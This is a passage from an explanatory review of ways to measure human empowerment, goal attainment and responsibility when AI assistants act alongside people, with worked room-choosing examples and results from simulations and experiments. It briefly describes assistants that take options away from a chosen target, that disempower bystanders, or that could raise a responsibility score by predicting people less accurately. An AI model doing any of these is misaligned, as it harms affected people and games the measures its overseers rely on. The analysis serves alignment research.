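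The second test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained by imitation playing the human's role. The new method averaged 72, 8.4 and 91 points in the game's three kitchens, while an assistant that acted at random averaged 59, 6.0 and 69. Random assistance is a more informative comparison than the rival methods, since Du and colleagues' method never beat it and a method that inferred the human's reward scored only 39 in the third kitchen. The gain over random assistance was moderate, and no people took part in the test.

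In one kitchen episode, one pot on the stove was nearly full and the other was empty. The assistant waited for the human to put an onion into the empty pot, then added another onion to it. Topping up the fuller pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the human's lead gave the human's choice of pot more effect on what happened next, which is what the objective rewards.

### Whose ability counts

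Each of these experiments involved one person. Myers and colleagues point out that anyone using the method must decide whom to empower, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that takes options away from a chosen target, such as a political opponent. Even without hostile intent, empowering one party can reduce another's options.

When several agents act in the same world, each one's actions disturb the others' channels. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) compute each agent's capacity by treating everyone else's actions as noise. Each agent has limited effort to divide among its possible actions, and the calculation adjusts one agent's allocation at a time until no agent can increase its capacity by changing its own.

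They applied this to two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic cord, each controlled to increase its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the cord. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. If one pendulum was controlled to increase the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could stand upright even with motors too weak to manage it alone.

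In a simulated flock of 100, one member was the leader and the rest acted to empower it. They ended up flying in line with one another while the leader flew the opposite way, so the leader gained freedom to differ from the group and the others lost their freedom of direction. These are simple machines, and this isn't evidence about how people behave, but it shows that the trade-off can follow from the objective alone.

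Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied the case closest to a personal assistant. Their worlds contain a user, an assistant that serves the user, and a bystander whom the assistant's objective ignores. The bystander is *disempowered* if their empowerment, summed over an episode, is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant. This can happen without anyone intending it. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, for instance by closing a passage that both could have used. If the assistant takes such actions often enough, the bystander's losses exceed their gains elsewhere.

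Yang and colleagues randomly generated 400 layouts of a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant once to maximise the user's empowerment and once to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment objective | Goal inference |
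|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objectives differed little when the assistant was weak but greatly when it was powerful. To explain the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal stops the bystander's movements because they interfere with that goal. The empowerment assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has already allowed for those movements and gains less by preventing them. On this account, the low figure of 27% results more from how the assistant models the bystander than from any concern for them.

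The percentages don't estimate how often disempowerment would occur in ordinary shared spaces, because the program that generated the layouts put the user where boxes could trap them and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path. Yang and colleagues also estimate what they call effective empowerment by having everyone act at random over three steps, so their estimate describes neither how the bystander actually behaves nor the most influence the bystander could have.

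Whether an assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on the baseline, which here was an assistant that acted at random. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant left them there because the user never needed that corner. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant may free the bystander by accident. It would not have counted if the baseline had been an idle assistant.

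One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of these, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a conference abstract by three of the same researchers (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), describes extensions that let an assistant empower one person "without harming another". The abstract gives no figures, and the results of the joint objective are less encouraging than that description.

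An unweighted sum also ignores how ability is distributed. If two people share a hall, an assistant that opens four rooms to one of them and leaves the other a single room scores 2 + 0 = 2 bits, the same as one that opens two rooms to each (1 + 1). Weights could break the tie, but somebody has to choose them, and Yang and colleagues see no ground truth about whom to put first. The assistant would also need to know what actions are open to every bystander, which may be unrealistic for strangers.

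## Measuring ability by the goals a person could attain

Empowerment counts options that nobody wants, so an assistant that maximises it may give people control over trivial things instead of helping them get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a small world, in which an assistant must choose between two settings, to prove that this can happen and show how large the effect can be.

### A board of useless toggles

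The person starts in a hub with four rooms leading off it and has four possible goals, one for each room. Next to the person is a board of seven toggles, or two-position switches, which don't affect any of these goals. The assistant can either make the toggles work, which blocks the way to the rooms, or open the way to the rooms, which freezes the toggles. Either way, the person has three steps.

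With working toggles, the person has eight distinguishable options at each of the three steps, since they can flip one of the seven toggles or leave them all alone. That gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With open rooms, they can enter one of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the toggles. The person then can't attain their goal, whichever it is, although open rooms would have let them attain it.

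Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, so being able to choose *when* to enter a room adds to the score. Counting only final states gives smaller numbers but the same ranking. Three steps can produce 64 arrangements of the toggles (6 bits), compared with five final positions with the rooms open (about 2.32 bits). The example would also work with two toggles instead of seven, since there would be 3³ = 27 histories, still more than 13.

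A designer who noticed the problem could leave the toggles out of the state, but would then have to decide which differences people might care about. A designer who can do that can write down the possible goals directly.

### Scrambled interfaces

One way to include goals is to measure how clearly a person's goal shows in what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define *goal revelation* as the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting history. It is zero with working toggles, because the person fails in the same way whichever room they want to reach. With open rooms it is 2 bits, the maximum for four equally likely goals. Goal revelation therefore ranks the two settings correctly.

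Goal revelation can also be at its maximum for an interface that never works. Suppose somebody miswires the asking assistant in the four-room example, so that a request for A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. An onlooker who knows the wiring can still tell which room a person wanted from the one they end up in, so goal revelation stays at 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no relabelling of this kind changes it. In their numerical example, an interface attains each of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal, which gives 0.9 bits. Swapping the two goal outcomes leaves the score at 0.9 bits, but the person then never gets what they want.

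The proof assumes that the person keeps asking for A when they want A. A real person might notice the miswiring and ask for D instead, and then the interface would work again. Empowerment stays at 2 bits because it allows for every way of choosing requests, including the one that undoes the miswiring. But being able to adapt in this way doesn't help someone who uses the interface only once.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had described a simpler version of the problem in *First Contact*, which concerns interfaces for people who can't use ordinary controls. Randomly rearranging a keyboard's keys makes it much harder to use, but doesn't change how much information passes from keypress to typed character. They assumed that people's commands become noisier when an interface confuses them, so they added a second term to the objective, the mutual information between the situation and the user's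 command, which is low when people press keys haphazardly.

The combined score was tested on 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing games. In each of five domains, people performed best with the highest-scoring interface, although the average rank correlation between score and performance was a moderate 0.43. The remedy depends on confusion showing up as noise. Someone who confidently asks the miswired assistant for A produces no such noise, so the assistant could score well until that person noticed the error.

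### Goal power

Goal power avoids this problem because it is based on attainment. To compute it, Heitzig and Potham use a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each one. The person's chance of attaining goal g from state s, written C(s, g), is

- 1 if g already holds in s,
- 0 if s is a final state in which g doesn't hold, and
- γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′ in all other cases.

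The average uses the person's policy for that goal and the same assistant policy for every goal. The discount γ makes later success count for less. If γ is 1, C is the probability that the person would attain the goal.

Goal power combines these chances over all the goals on the list:

W(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1 and usually 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits, the same as someone with k distinguishable outcomes has in empowerment. Uncertain goals count for less than their probability. With an exponent of 2, a goal that the person would attain half the time contributes only a quarter as much as a certain one.

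Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use the exponent to favor reliability, and they illustrate this with coins. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, or 1 bit. A choice of which of two coins to toss, where the coins have four different results between them, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because choosing a coin still narrows four possible results to two.

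### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive both formulas from axioms, but the axioms determine the second more fully than the first. The axioms require C to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and to be 1 only when it already holds. Until then, C must depend continuously on the chances at the next step and rise with them. An independence condition adds that if two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, that state must not affect which ranks higher. By the theorem that underlies expected utility, C must then be built from an average of some increasing function of the next step's chances. Many formulas meet this requirement. Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest, and call this a "pragmatic choice".

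The axioms for combining goals lead to the logarithm of a sum in four steps:

1. The names of the goals don't matter, and a better chance at any goal means more power. A goal with the same chance in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Goal power must therefore be an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.
2. Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore grow faster than the chance itself.
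3. Multiplying every chance by the same factor, as an equal delay would, never reverses a ranking. Together with the first two steps, this leaves only terms of the form C^ζ with ζ above 1.
4. Power over unrelated matters adds up. Someone who can choose among four rooms and, separately, between two lamp settings has 4 × 2 = 8 combinations. Their power should be 2 + 1 = 3 bits, which requires a logarithm.

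The second step is the most open to dispute. Suppose two doors each open half the time. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, or −1 bit. If one door always opened and the other never did, the sum would be 1, or 0 bits. An assistant that maximises goal power would therefore guarantee one room and close off the other rather than leave both uncertain, even though someone who wanted the second room would be worse off.

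Which exponent to use remains an open question. Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 mainly on grounds of symmetry. If a person can attain any of k goals for certain, they have log₂ k bits, and if one outcome is certain whatever they do, they have 0. If chance alone picks among k equally likely outcomes, an exponent of 2 gives −log₂ k, the exact opposite of full control. In the four-room example, a person has −2 bits if an assistant carries them to a random room, and 0 if it always carries them to room B. It isn't obvious that they have less power in the first case, since they have no say in where they go in either case.

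These negative scores are possible only without *coverage*, another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. Under coverage, the person has always attained at least one goal already, so the sum is at least 1 and goal power is never below 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the axiom because they don't want to count a goal as attained before anyone has acted. Without it, goal power falls to minus infinity when no goal is attainable. They keep Heitzig and Potham's formula, although its proof relies on coverage.

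### The five assistants

The table applies goal power to the four-room example, with no discounting and an exponent of 2. The possible goals are being in A, B, C or D, and the records point to room B. Being in the hall isn't a goal, so coverage doesn't hold.

| Assistant | Chance of attaining A | B | C | D | Sum of squares | Goal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Minus infinity |
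| Clearing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Asking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Guessing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Switching | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0.42 bits |

The guessing assistant is usually right about which room people want, but it leaves them with 0 bits of ability by this measure. If they wanted room A instead of B, it would still guess B, so B is the only goal they could attain.

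A designer could easily get this wrong by using the 90% success rate as the chance of reaching every room, which gives 4 × 0.9² = 3.24, or about 1.70 bits. That score is correct for the asking assistant that mishears one request in ten, because it would take the person to A nine times out of ten if they wanted A.

The switching assistant scores less than its 1 bit of empowerment because a person who objects avoids the announced room but reaches the one they want only a third of the time.

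Unlike empowerment, goal power gives the idle and guessing assistants different scores. The size of the difference depends on which goals the set covers. If being in the hall were a fifth goal, the person would have attained it at the start, and every sum would rise by 1. The idle assistant would then score 0 bits, the guessing assistant 1, the switching assistant 1.22, and the clearing and asking assistants 2.32.

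In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. An assistant that maximised empowerment might well have learned to do the same, because opening the door also gives the person more places to go. So although the test shows that a robot can learn from goal power, it doesn't show that goal power is a better measure than empowerment.

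### From attainment to capacity

Goal power and empowerment are related more closely than these differences suggest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities:

floor set by goal power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

*Realised influence*, technically called directed information, is the information that the person's actual actions contribute to the history, added up step by step. It is closely related to effective empowerment and allows for people reacting to what they see along the way.

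The first inequality holds because attained goals are easy to read. Suppose an onlooker always guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so the history must contain information about the goal. The argument assumes that all N goals are equally likely and that no history satisfies two of them. A result called Fano's inequality then turns the onlooker's largest possible error rate, p = 1 − 2ᵂ/N, into a minimum amount of information:

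log₂ N − h(p) − p log₂(N − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If p is above (N − 1)/N, the rate for blind guessing, the floor is 0.

The second inequality holds because the person's goal can affect the world only through what they do, so the history can't contain more information about the goal than their actions put into it. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over ways of choosing actions, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways.

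The switching assistant shows how far apart the four quantities can be. Suppose it announces room B, and the person is equally likely to want any of the four rooms. They keep quiet if they want B and object otherwise. The room they end up in shows whether they objected, so goal revelation and realised influence are both about 0.81 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit. Goal power is 0.42 bits, so p is 2/3 and the floor is only about 0.03.

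The other 1.19 bits of uncertainty about the goal remain because a person who wants A behaves exactly like one who wants C or D. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this *aliasing*. Goals can also stay hidden through *ambiguity*, when people behave differently but the same things happen.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The toggle board has 9 bits of empowerment but no goal revelation, and the miswired assistant has full goal revelation although nobody attains their goal. Raising goal power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the other three quantities, but raising any of them does not guarantee that anyone attains their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that developers can estimate from logs of real use.

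To compare the quantities in environments not designed to separate them, they simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was a goal. The probabilities were random, and the person always took the action most likely to attain their goal. The exponent was 1.

The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. The averages were 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 for goal revelation and 0.274 for the floor. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, while the state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor in 41.8%. Picking blindly from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement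 when they describe it as close to a coin flip.

Empowerment and goal power agreed less when there were more goals and actions. The simulation also left out both causes of serious disagreement, since every outcome was a goal and no interface was scrambled. The two measures could differ far more in a world with many outcomes that nobody cares about.

### Choosing the goals and modelling the person

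Goal power depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose a designer replaces "be in room B" with ten goals, one for each part of room B, and the person can walk freely once inside. An assistant that opens only room B now scores log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, while one that opens the other three rooms scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, even though the more detailed description makes room B no more valuable to anyone. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest making every state a possible goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. On the toggle board, however, this brings back the original defect. Working toggles would score log₂ 64 = 6 bits and open rooms log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32, the same as when empowerment counts only final states.

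They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, which would put the measure somewhere between goal power and an assistance game. In the four-room example, room B would have a weight of 0.9, based on the records. The asking assistant would then score log₂ 1 = 0 bits and the guessing assistant log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15. The gap would shrink from 2 bits to about 0.15, because an assistant that ignores the person loses little when its guess about them is probably right.

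The list can also include goals about *how* something happens, if the state records enough of the past. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of eating an apple after finishing the coffee. A designer could likewise add "reach room A on foot" and a similar goal for each of the other rooms. The clearing assistant would then make eight goals attainable (3 bits), but the asking assistant would still make only four (2 bits). The longer list would suit someone who wants to do the walking, like the novelist who wants to do the writing, though the measure would still show only that they could walk there.

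The assistant's model of the person matters just as much. Suppose the clearing assistant has opened all four doors, but they have no labels and the person doesn't know where each one leads. The person chooses at random and reaches the room they want a quarter of the time, so their goal power is −2 bits. Labels would raise it to 2 bits. Empowerment is 2 bits either way because it doesn't depend on what the person knows. Goal power therefore gives the assistant a good reason to inform people, but only if the assistant's model of them is right. If the assistant wrongly assumes that the person knows where the doors lead, it already calculates their goal power as 2 bits and has no reason to add labels.

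Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate model makes people look more capable than they are. The chain of inequalities has the same weakness, since it applies to the real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate. It also assumes that everyone can observe the full state, and that the person has one goal during a limited period.

### Why none of these measures the control a person exerted

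Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reject the interpretation of realised influence as a measure of what a person did, although it looks the most like one because it concerns the person's actual actions. Their reason is that someone who pursues a known goal without leaving anything to chance scores 0 bits, just as the person who always walks to room B scores 0 bits under effective empowerment.

The score also depends on what the onlooker knows beforehand. The same walk to room B scores 0 bits if the onlooker knows the person wants to go there, and 2 bits if the onlooker thinks all four rooms are equally likely.

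Goal power doesn't have this problem, because it includes every goal on the list, however likely the person is to want it. It is 2 bits for both onlookers. But it is also 2 bits if the asking assistant carries the person to room B, so it can't show how much of the journey was the person's doing.

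## Measuring how far a person brought about an outcome

A person can help bring about an outcome by *choosing* it, by being *necessary* for it, or by *carrying it out*. When a new house is built, for example, the client chooses the design, the planning officer could refuse permission, and the builders do the work. The designer of a human-authorship objective has to decide which kind of involvement to require, because an assistant can satisfy one requirement and fail the others.

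Carrying out is the easiest to measure. You count the steps that led to the outcome and take the share that the person performed. In the four-room example, someone who walks into room B takes all three steps and scores 1, while someone an assistant carries there scores 0. The result depends on which steps count. The clearing happens before the clock starts, so this count leaves it out. Including it, at one step for each of the four doors, would lower the walker's share to 3/7, or about 0.43. The count also leaves out who decided, so a person who walks into room B on somebody else's orders scores 1, and the client who commissioned the house scores 0.

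### When two causes are each enough

Whether an outcome depended on the person is a counterfactual question, and the but-for test is the simplest way to answer it. The asking assistant's passenger passes this test, because a different request would have taken them to a different room.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose an assistant carries the person to room B if the person asks for it or the old records point to it, and both happen. The person would have gone to B without asking, and would also have gone there if the records had pointed elsewhere. The test therefore implies that neither the request nor the records caused the journey.

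*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, in which no single vote made a difference. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but her throw isn't a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

They use a repair that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. It requires a causal model, which consists of variables (such as whether Suzy throws) and an equation for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. A candidate is a cause of an outcome if it passes four checks:

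1. The candidate and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some way of setting other variables, called a *contingency*, under which the outcome would disappear if the candidate did.
3. Under the same contingency, the outcome still occurs if the candidate does, even if you put any of the events that link the two back to how they actually were.
4. The candidate has no superfluous parts. (Suzy throwing and sneezing is not a cause, because the sneeze adds nothing.)

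For the assistant that follows either the request or the records, the contingency is that the records point to room C. In that case, the person goes to room B if and only if they ask for it, so the request is a cause after all.

Check 3 stops the method from accepting too many causes. Billy's throw passes check 2, because if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Billy threw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If you keep that fact, the bottle stays whole when Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, so his throw fails check 3. The check rules out his throw only if the model has separate variables for throwing and hitting. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, Billy's throw is a cause too.

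*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) explains that Halpern describes check 2 as a necessity condition and check 3 as a sufficiency condition. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern proposed a stricter definition than his earlier one. Under the stricter definition, a contingency may hold other facts as they actually were but may not change them. No single voter causes the 11–0 win under this definition, but any six voters together do, because the other candidate would have won if all six had voted differently. Things people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under this definition, so a designer who adopts it should give the person credit for being part of a cause.

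### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern extended the original definition to measure how responsible a cause is for an outcome. Let k be the smallest number of changes to other facts that would make the outcome depend on the possible cause. Its *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it isn't a cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six supporters has a degree of 1 and each of the five opponents has a degree of 0.

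The same arithmetic applies if most of the voters are machines. Suppose the person and ten prediction programs each vote for a room, and an assistant goes to the one with a majority. If all 11 vote for room B, the person has a degree of 1/6. If five of the programs vote for room C instead, the person has a degree of 1. With 1,000 programs that all agree with the person, the degree is 1/501. The person's own action, voting for room B, is the same in each case.

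Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6. The person the asking assistant carried to room B has a degree of 1 for being there, and so does the assistant, because the person would still be in the hall if it had not carried them. A degree of 1 for the person therefore doesn't limit the AI's degree of responsibility.

The degree also counts changes regardless of their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election where one voter has eight votes and can split them. A second voter becomes decisive if the first splits their votes 4–4, which is one change, so the second voter's degree is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had 1,000. Someone whose say in a decision is tiny compared with an AI's could therefore also have a degree of 1/2.

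The degree also depends on how the modeller sets up the case. In the crude model of the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1/2, because her throw becomes decisive only if Billy doesn't throw. In the finer model it is 1, because her throw is decisive if you hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, which requires no change to what actually happened. But this means imagining that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an unbroken bottle and misses. If the modeller rules that out as unreasonable, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern proved that, even with an agreed model, computing the degree is so hard in the worst case that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

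### The uncertainty left to the person

The degree of responsibility describes one known event in a world without chance. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that a system's designer needs something else, which is the person's average contribution over all the events that may occur. They start from the entropy of the outcome and take the share that remains once you know everything about the machine:

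Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the outcome, the action that the person and machine jointly take. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's observations, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The score is 0 if the Y variables determine the outcome and 1 if they carry no information about it. The score is therefore a natural measure of how far the person *chose* the outcome.

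Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies each object as a target or not and leaves the final decision to an operator. The outcome is then the operator's decision X, and the machine's part is its classification Y, so the formula becomes

H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

(Both Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, and Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, print the numerator as H(X, Y) − H(X). That is a misprint, since it would measure the uncertainty about the machine given the person's decision.)

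Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrules one classification in ten, equally often for targets and non-targets. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X | Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. An operator who always follows the machine has a share of 0, despite making every final decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human contributes anything.

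One version of the weapon fires only if the operator authorises it, and the other fires unless the operator aborts. Douer and Meyer count doing nothing as a decision like any other, so an operator who makes the same decisions gets the same score in both versions.

The share also depends on whether the person and the machine weigh the possible errors in the same way. When they do, the model predicts a share of 12% for a person of poor ability with a much better machine. The predicted share rises to 73% if the machine gives far more weight to missing a target than the person does, because the person should then follow its advice less.

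### The four-room example scored

To use the formula here, you have to decide which of the assistant's variables to include. The asking assistant selects a room after it hears the request, and that selection determines where the person goes. Taken literally, the formula includes the selection, so the person scores 0 even though their request determined the room. The shares in the table therefore include only what the assistant had before the person spoke and any random pick it would make later. They are averages over many journeys in which people want each room equally often, so H(Z) is 2 bits. The other two columns describe one journey, on which the person wants room B and ends up there.

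| Assistant | Chose it (share of uncertainty) | It needed them (degree of responsibility) | Carried it out (share of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nobody arrives | Nobody arrives | Nobody arrives |
| Clearing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearing, with the old records on file | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching | 0.23 | 1 | 0 |

The switching assistant gets a perfect score in the middle column because the person's silence counts as a but-for cause with a degree of 1. The assistant announced room B, the person said nothing, and it carried them there. If they had objected, they would be in another room. An assistant that guesses and offers to undo its guess can therefore pass a test of whether the outcome depended on the person, even if the person never does anything.

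Excluding omissions would be too crude. Someone who reads a letter that an assistant has drafted, thinks it over and lets it go out has taken part in the decision, and a measure that ignored omissions would miss this. Describing the outcome more broadly, as leaving the hall, doesn't help either. The silent passenger is then not a but-for cause, because the assistant would have carried them somewhere anyway. But the walker isn't one either, because they couldn't choose to stay and any of the four doors would have let them out.

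Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* handles some of these cases better. It averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A passenger who thinks there is an even chance that the assistant would ignore an objection would have a degree of blame of 1/2 for staying silent, and one who is sure it would ignore them would have 0. Despite its name, the measure works equally well for welcome outcomes. Using degree of blame doesn't change the score of a passenger who knows they can object and never bothers to.

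The share of uncertainty does show that the switching assistant made most of the decision. Once you know the assistant's guess and the room it would pick at random after an objection, the only uncertainty left is whether the person objects. That happens 10% of the time, so 0.47 of the 2 bits remain, and the person's share is 0.23. If you leave out the random pick, the person gets credit for it and their share rises to 0.31.

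A person who walked to the room unaided while the assistant had the old records on file gets exactly the same score. The records leave about 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the room, and 0.63/2 is about 0.31. The assistant didn't use the records, and the person chose the room and walked there just as they would have without them. If the records were 99% accurate instead of 90%, the person's share would be about 0.05.

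Like mutual information, the formula measures how well the machine's variables predict the outcome, not how much they influence it. If an inspector and a machine both classified every object correctly without consulting each other, the inspector's share would be 0. An AI that aimed to raise this share would therefore gain by predicting people less accurately.

A causal version of the score would measure each person's share after the records are shuffled. The walker still goes where they want, but the records no longer predict the room, so the walker's share returns to 1. The guessing assistant's passenger still scores 0. With the switching assistant, shuffled records make three guesses in four wrong, so the person objects far more often and their share rises from 0.23 to 0.41. But 0.41 describes a worse assistant than the one they have. Outside a simulation, shuffling would also make real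 passengers put up with the bad guesses.

### Judging a single event

The share of uncertainty is an average, so it can't show who brought about a particular outcome. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) still use the formula for a long series of past events, where the probabilities can be estimated from what happened. For a single event, they first check whether the machine acted alone, as when a car brakes automatically. If it did, the person contributed nothing. If the person selected the action, they apply two further measures.

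One of them concerns the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the situation, based on the machine's information alone, the person's alone, and the best combination of both. The person's share is

D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person)],

where D is the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The share is high when the combined estimate is close to the person's own and far from the machine's.

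In Douer and Meyer's example, 20% of items are signals that the person should accept, and the rest are noise. The machine classifies an item as a signal, and its report alone would make a signal 72% likely. The person's own observation alone would make a signal only 1% likely. Together, they make it 8% likely. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 to the machine's estimate and 0.16 to the person's, so the person supplied about 79% of the information, even though the machine is generally better at telling signals from noise.

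The other measure scores how reasonable the decision was. It divides e^U for the action the person took by e^U for the best action available, where U is the expected payoff. In the example, rejecting the item had an expected payoff of 7.6 and accepting it had one of −8.4, so the person's decision to reject it scores 1, even though the item turned out to be a signal. Scores between 0 and 1 are rare, because the exponential exaggerates differences in payoff. Scores also depend on the units used for payoffs. An action worth 1 less than the best scores 0.37, but it scores less than 0.0001 if you express the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size.

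The predictable walker scores much higher on the information measure than on the average share. They know which room they want, so adding the records to what they know leaves the estimate unchanged, and their share is 1. But the switching assistant's silent passenger also knows which room they want, and also scores 1 if silence counts as selecting an action. The measure shows whose information went into a choice, but not how much the choice determined the outcome.

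*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses a causal model to assign responsibility for bad outcomes. An action's *blameworthiness* is how much it raises the probability of the bad outcome compared with a reference action, or 0 if it doesn't raise it. This value can then be reduced if the action saves effort. If the bad outcome is failing to reach the room you want, using the guessing assistant has a blameworthiness of 0.1 compared with using the asking assistant, which never fails, and 0 compared with using the idle assistant, which always fails.

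Qi and colleagues assign responsibility for a particular error by asking whether it would also have happened if a human had decided alone. If not, the error was avoidable, and they hold the AI and the designer of its rule for requesting help responsible. If it would have happened anyway, they hold the human responsible when the AI had passed the case to them, and the AI and the designer when it hadn't.

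Qi and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one playing the human doctor. The combined system made 158 errors. The "doctor" would have avoided 73 of them but made the other 85 as well, and the AI had passed only 2 of those 85 cases to the "doctor". The method therefore assigns 156 errors to the AI and the designer, even though passing the case on would have changed nothing for 83 of them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the assignment by how a responsible AI ought to behave, which makes it a judgement about duties as well as causes.

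Their other test, on essay grading, doesn't follow their own definition. They report a blameworthiness of 0.522, which is the gap between the grades' score of 0.478 and 1, the score for perfect agreement with the official grades. But they don't subtract the disagreement that human graders alone would have produced. The method also doesn't cover good outcomes, so it can't be used to decide who deserves credit when the guessing assistant guesses right.

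### How people judge the matter

In their 2019 experiments, Douer and Meyer compared the share that their formula predicts with the share people actually had and the responsibility they felt. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors who had to reject defective rectangles, which were taller on average than the others. A classification system helped them by showing a red or green light. One version of the system was right 69% of the time and another 87%. Some students got rectangles that were easier to tell apart, which made them better judges than the rest. The predictions assume that people make the best possible use of the light.

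| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

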